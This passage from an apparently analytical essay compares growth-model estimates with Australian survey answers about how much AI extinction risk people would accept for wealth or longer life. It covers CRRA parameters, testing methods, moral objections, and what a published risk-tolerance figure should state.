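| γ = 4.5, v = 6, R = 2% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
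| γ = 2, v = 49, R = 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| γ = 2, v = 6, R = 0.15% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 13.0% |

In the bottom row, a person who would accept a 13% risk for a tenfold rise accepts only 1% for infinite consumption. These answers can be consistent because the two cases differ in what happens without AI. If incomes would grow anyway, a very patient person gains little from getting rich sooner, so accepting only a small risk would reveal their low discount rate.

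It takes at least three answers to test the formula, because two will nearly always fit some γ and v. If someone's first two answers imply γ = 2 and v = 6, they should accept a 14% risk for a fiftyfold rise in consumption, and an answer of 30% would mean that CRRA utility doesn't describe them.

Rounding is a serious problem for this method because people tend to answer with numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. If someone whose true limits are 7.7% and 13% answers 5% and 10%, the researcher will infer that γ is about 1.7 and v is 10.5. If they answer 10% both times, no value of γ fits. The method is more useful for the median answers of large groups, or for choice experiments that don't ask people for a number.

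### Putting both methods in one survey

A survey can also collect the model's inputs from the people who answer the extinction question. Suppose a respondent would pay $400 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $4 million. If they have 40 years left and consume $40,000 a year, their v is 2.5. If they also say that $1,000 would matter as much to a family like theirs as $4,000 would to a family with twice the income, their γ is 2. The highest extinction risk the model predicts they would accept for a tenfold rise in consumption is then 0.9/(0.9 + 2.5), or 26%, which the researcher can compare with the limit they state.

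Even if people's stated limits are much lower than the predicted ones, the two might be correlated. People who value their own safety more should accept less extinction risk for wealth. A strong correlation would suggest that the model includes the right considerations but omits something that lowers everyone's limit. No correlation would suggest that the survey answers are mostly noise, or that people don't think about extinction in these terms.

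By the calculations above, someone with 10 years left should accept several times as much risk for 20 more years as someone with 60 years left. Analyzing answers to the Australian gamble by age would test this without extra questions. One of the survey's researchers wrote in *Australians are concerned about AI risks* that adding another country costs little and mainly requires census data for adjusting the sample. Results from poorer countries would be especially useful, since the model with γ = 2 gives nonsensical values of life at low incomes.

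To test the extrapolation from small risks to large ones, a researcher could ask people how much extra consumption they would need to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, then 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Answers to the last question would distinguish log utility from γ = 2, because a person with v = 6 would need 95% more consumption under log utility and 200% more under γ = 2.

### Why the answers may differ

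Response error is one possible reason for the gap. People may react to the word "catastrophe" and ignore the 1%, or answer carelessly. But someone who merely treated the 1% as 5% should still have accepted the gamble, unless they had more than about 70 years left or placed little value on the extra years. Misjudging small probabilities would therefore not explain the refusals by itself.

The model's parameters may also be wrong for such a large gamble. For a gamble about wealth, the most likely source of error is γ. For the Australian gamble, it is the assumption that a life 50% longer is worth 50% more, which wage studies cannot test.

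People may also care about things that the model leaves out. Jones's planner, for example, treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population. If extinction is instead K times as bad as the separate deaths of everyone alive, the break-even probability falls to δ*/K. For a person who has 40 years left and values them all equally, K would have to be 33 to explain a 1% limit, or 16 with 3% discounting.

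Several milder views can together have the same effect as such an extreme one. Suppose a person has 40 years left, discounts at 3%, gives AI a 50% chance of delivering the extra 20 years, expects those years to be half as good as ordinary ones, and regards extinction as five times as bad as everyone's separate deaths. The highest extinction risk they would accept is 0.9%, so they would refuse the Australian gamble without making a reasoning error.

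Others object to the risk because society would impose it on them, whereas a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life. If everyone in the world answered as the Australians did, a 1% gamble would expose about 4 billion people who had said no. Someone might accept a 5% personal risk for a longer life and still think it wrong for anyone to make that choice for their neighbours or other people's children. The expected-utility formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who agreed to them.

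The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position taken in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in an online discussion of the paper complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one component of a fuller moral view, and that it is worth working out what each component implies.

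Adding values to the model wouldn't always lower the acceptable level of risk. According to the paper, people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster. Counting only existing people leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and including them would usually favour caution.

The following tests would help to tell the reasons apart:

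| Test | If the cause is response error | If the cause is extrapolated parameters | If the cause is omitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show separate groups risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Similar shares refuse | Refusals rise with the risk | Many refuse even 0.1% |
| Ask the same people again six months later | Many answers change | Answers stay similar | Answers stay similar |
| Offer the gamble to the respondent alone | No consistent change | Limits stay low | Limits rise |
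| Replace a 1% risk of extinction with the certain death of 1% of people | No consistent change | Limits stay the same | Limits rise if people especially mind extinction |
| Let a worldwide vote decide, instead of a company | No consistent change | Limits stay the same | Limits rise if people mind the lack of consent |

The gap between survey answers and model answers probably has more than one cause, and each would call for a different response. If the cause is response error, the survey needs fixing. If γ or the value of extra years is wrong, the modeller should change it. If people have values that the formula omits, no choice of γ, v and R will close the gap. A model can then match their answer to one question by chance but fail to match their answer to the next.

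### The case for each number

One argument for trusting the model's number is that it agrees with choices people make all the time. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000. At $250,000 per year of life, 20 more years are worth $5 million before discounting. Someone who turns down the 20 years to avoid the 1% risk is valuing their life very differently from how they do when choosing a job or driving, and it isn't obvious that their survey answer is the more considered one.

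The model also includes what people lose by refusing the gamble. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who will probably die without risky surgery, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in 16 months. The AI in the Australian gamble would only postpone deaths from ordinary causes, but a survey question that doesn't mention them makes refusing look harmless.

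In the debate over whether such a calculation should guide society, a defender of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that real decisions usually rest on a narrower basis, since voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia and not much to those in other countries. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds the model to a higher standard than ordinary politics, but it doesn't show that people would accept the model's answer.

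One argument for using the survey's number is that the public would bear the risk. Noetel also argues that AI's success depends on public trust, because people won't adopt a technology they consider unsafe. Only 23% of his respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. He cites forecasts of catastrophic risk by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%, so even the lowest forecast is above the maximum risk that half the sample would accept.

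Low trust in companies is a good reason for government to act. But if it led some respondents to disbelieve the stated 1% risk, their refusals reflect that distrust more than their view of how much risk is worth taking for longer lives.

Surveys also don't require researchers to choose a curvature parameter (γ) and a discount rate, as models do. These choices largely determine a model's answer. For a singularity with no medical benefits, Jones's estimates of acceptable risk run from 0.9% to 93%, depending on the two values, and few people outside economics could tell how much the choice had affected the result. Survey respondents can weigh consent, dread and the fate of future generations without anyone first writing these into a formula. Their answers do depend on how the questions are worded, but readers can judge the wording more easily than a value of γ, provided that the researcher publishes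 it.

### What a tolerance figure should state

Survey answers and model answers are both easy to misread without their conditions. A 1% risk could be a one-time risk or a yearly one, and 1% a year for 50 years comes to 39%. Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of human control over the future, as well as extinction, as an existential risk, so their term covers more than Jones's gamble does. A company could also quote a break-even probability as if it were a safe limit.

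The first column below lists the information that should accompany any published figure. The other columns apply the list to Jones's 4.9% and to the Australian gamble as Noetel reports it.

| What to state | The 4.9% from the growth model | The 1% that half the Australians refused |
|---|---|---|
| The bad outcome, and how many people it kills | Everyone dies | "Catastrophic risk", without a definition |
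| When the risk occurs | Once, on adoption | Not stated |
| The benefit, and how certain it is | 10% growth a year, certain if humanity survives | Solving climate change and 20 more years of life, certainty not stated |
| What happens without AI | 2% growth, a 1% death rate and no extinction | Not stated |
| Whether waiting could lower the risk | No | Not stated in the gamble, but offered in the delay question |
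| Whose tolerance it is | A planner who adds up everyone's welfare, including future people's | 933 Australians |
| What kind of limit it is | Break-even probability | At most about 1% for half the sample |
| How much worse extinction is than the same number of separate deaths | No worse | Left to respondents |
| Inputs, or exact wording and answer options | γ = 2, v = 6, R = 2% | Paraphrased |
| How people who refuse any risk, or don't answer, affect the result | Does not apply | Not stated |
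| How the figure changes with the inputs or the question | 1.9% at γ = 3, 29% if the death rate halves | Only one version reported |
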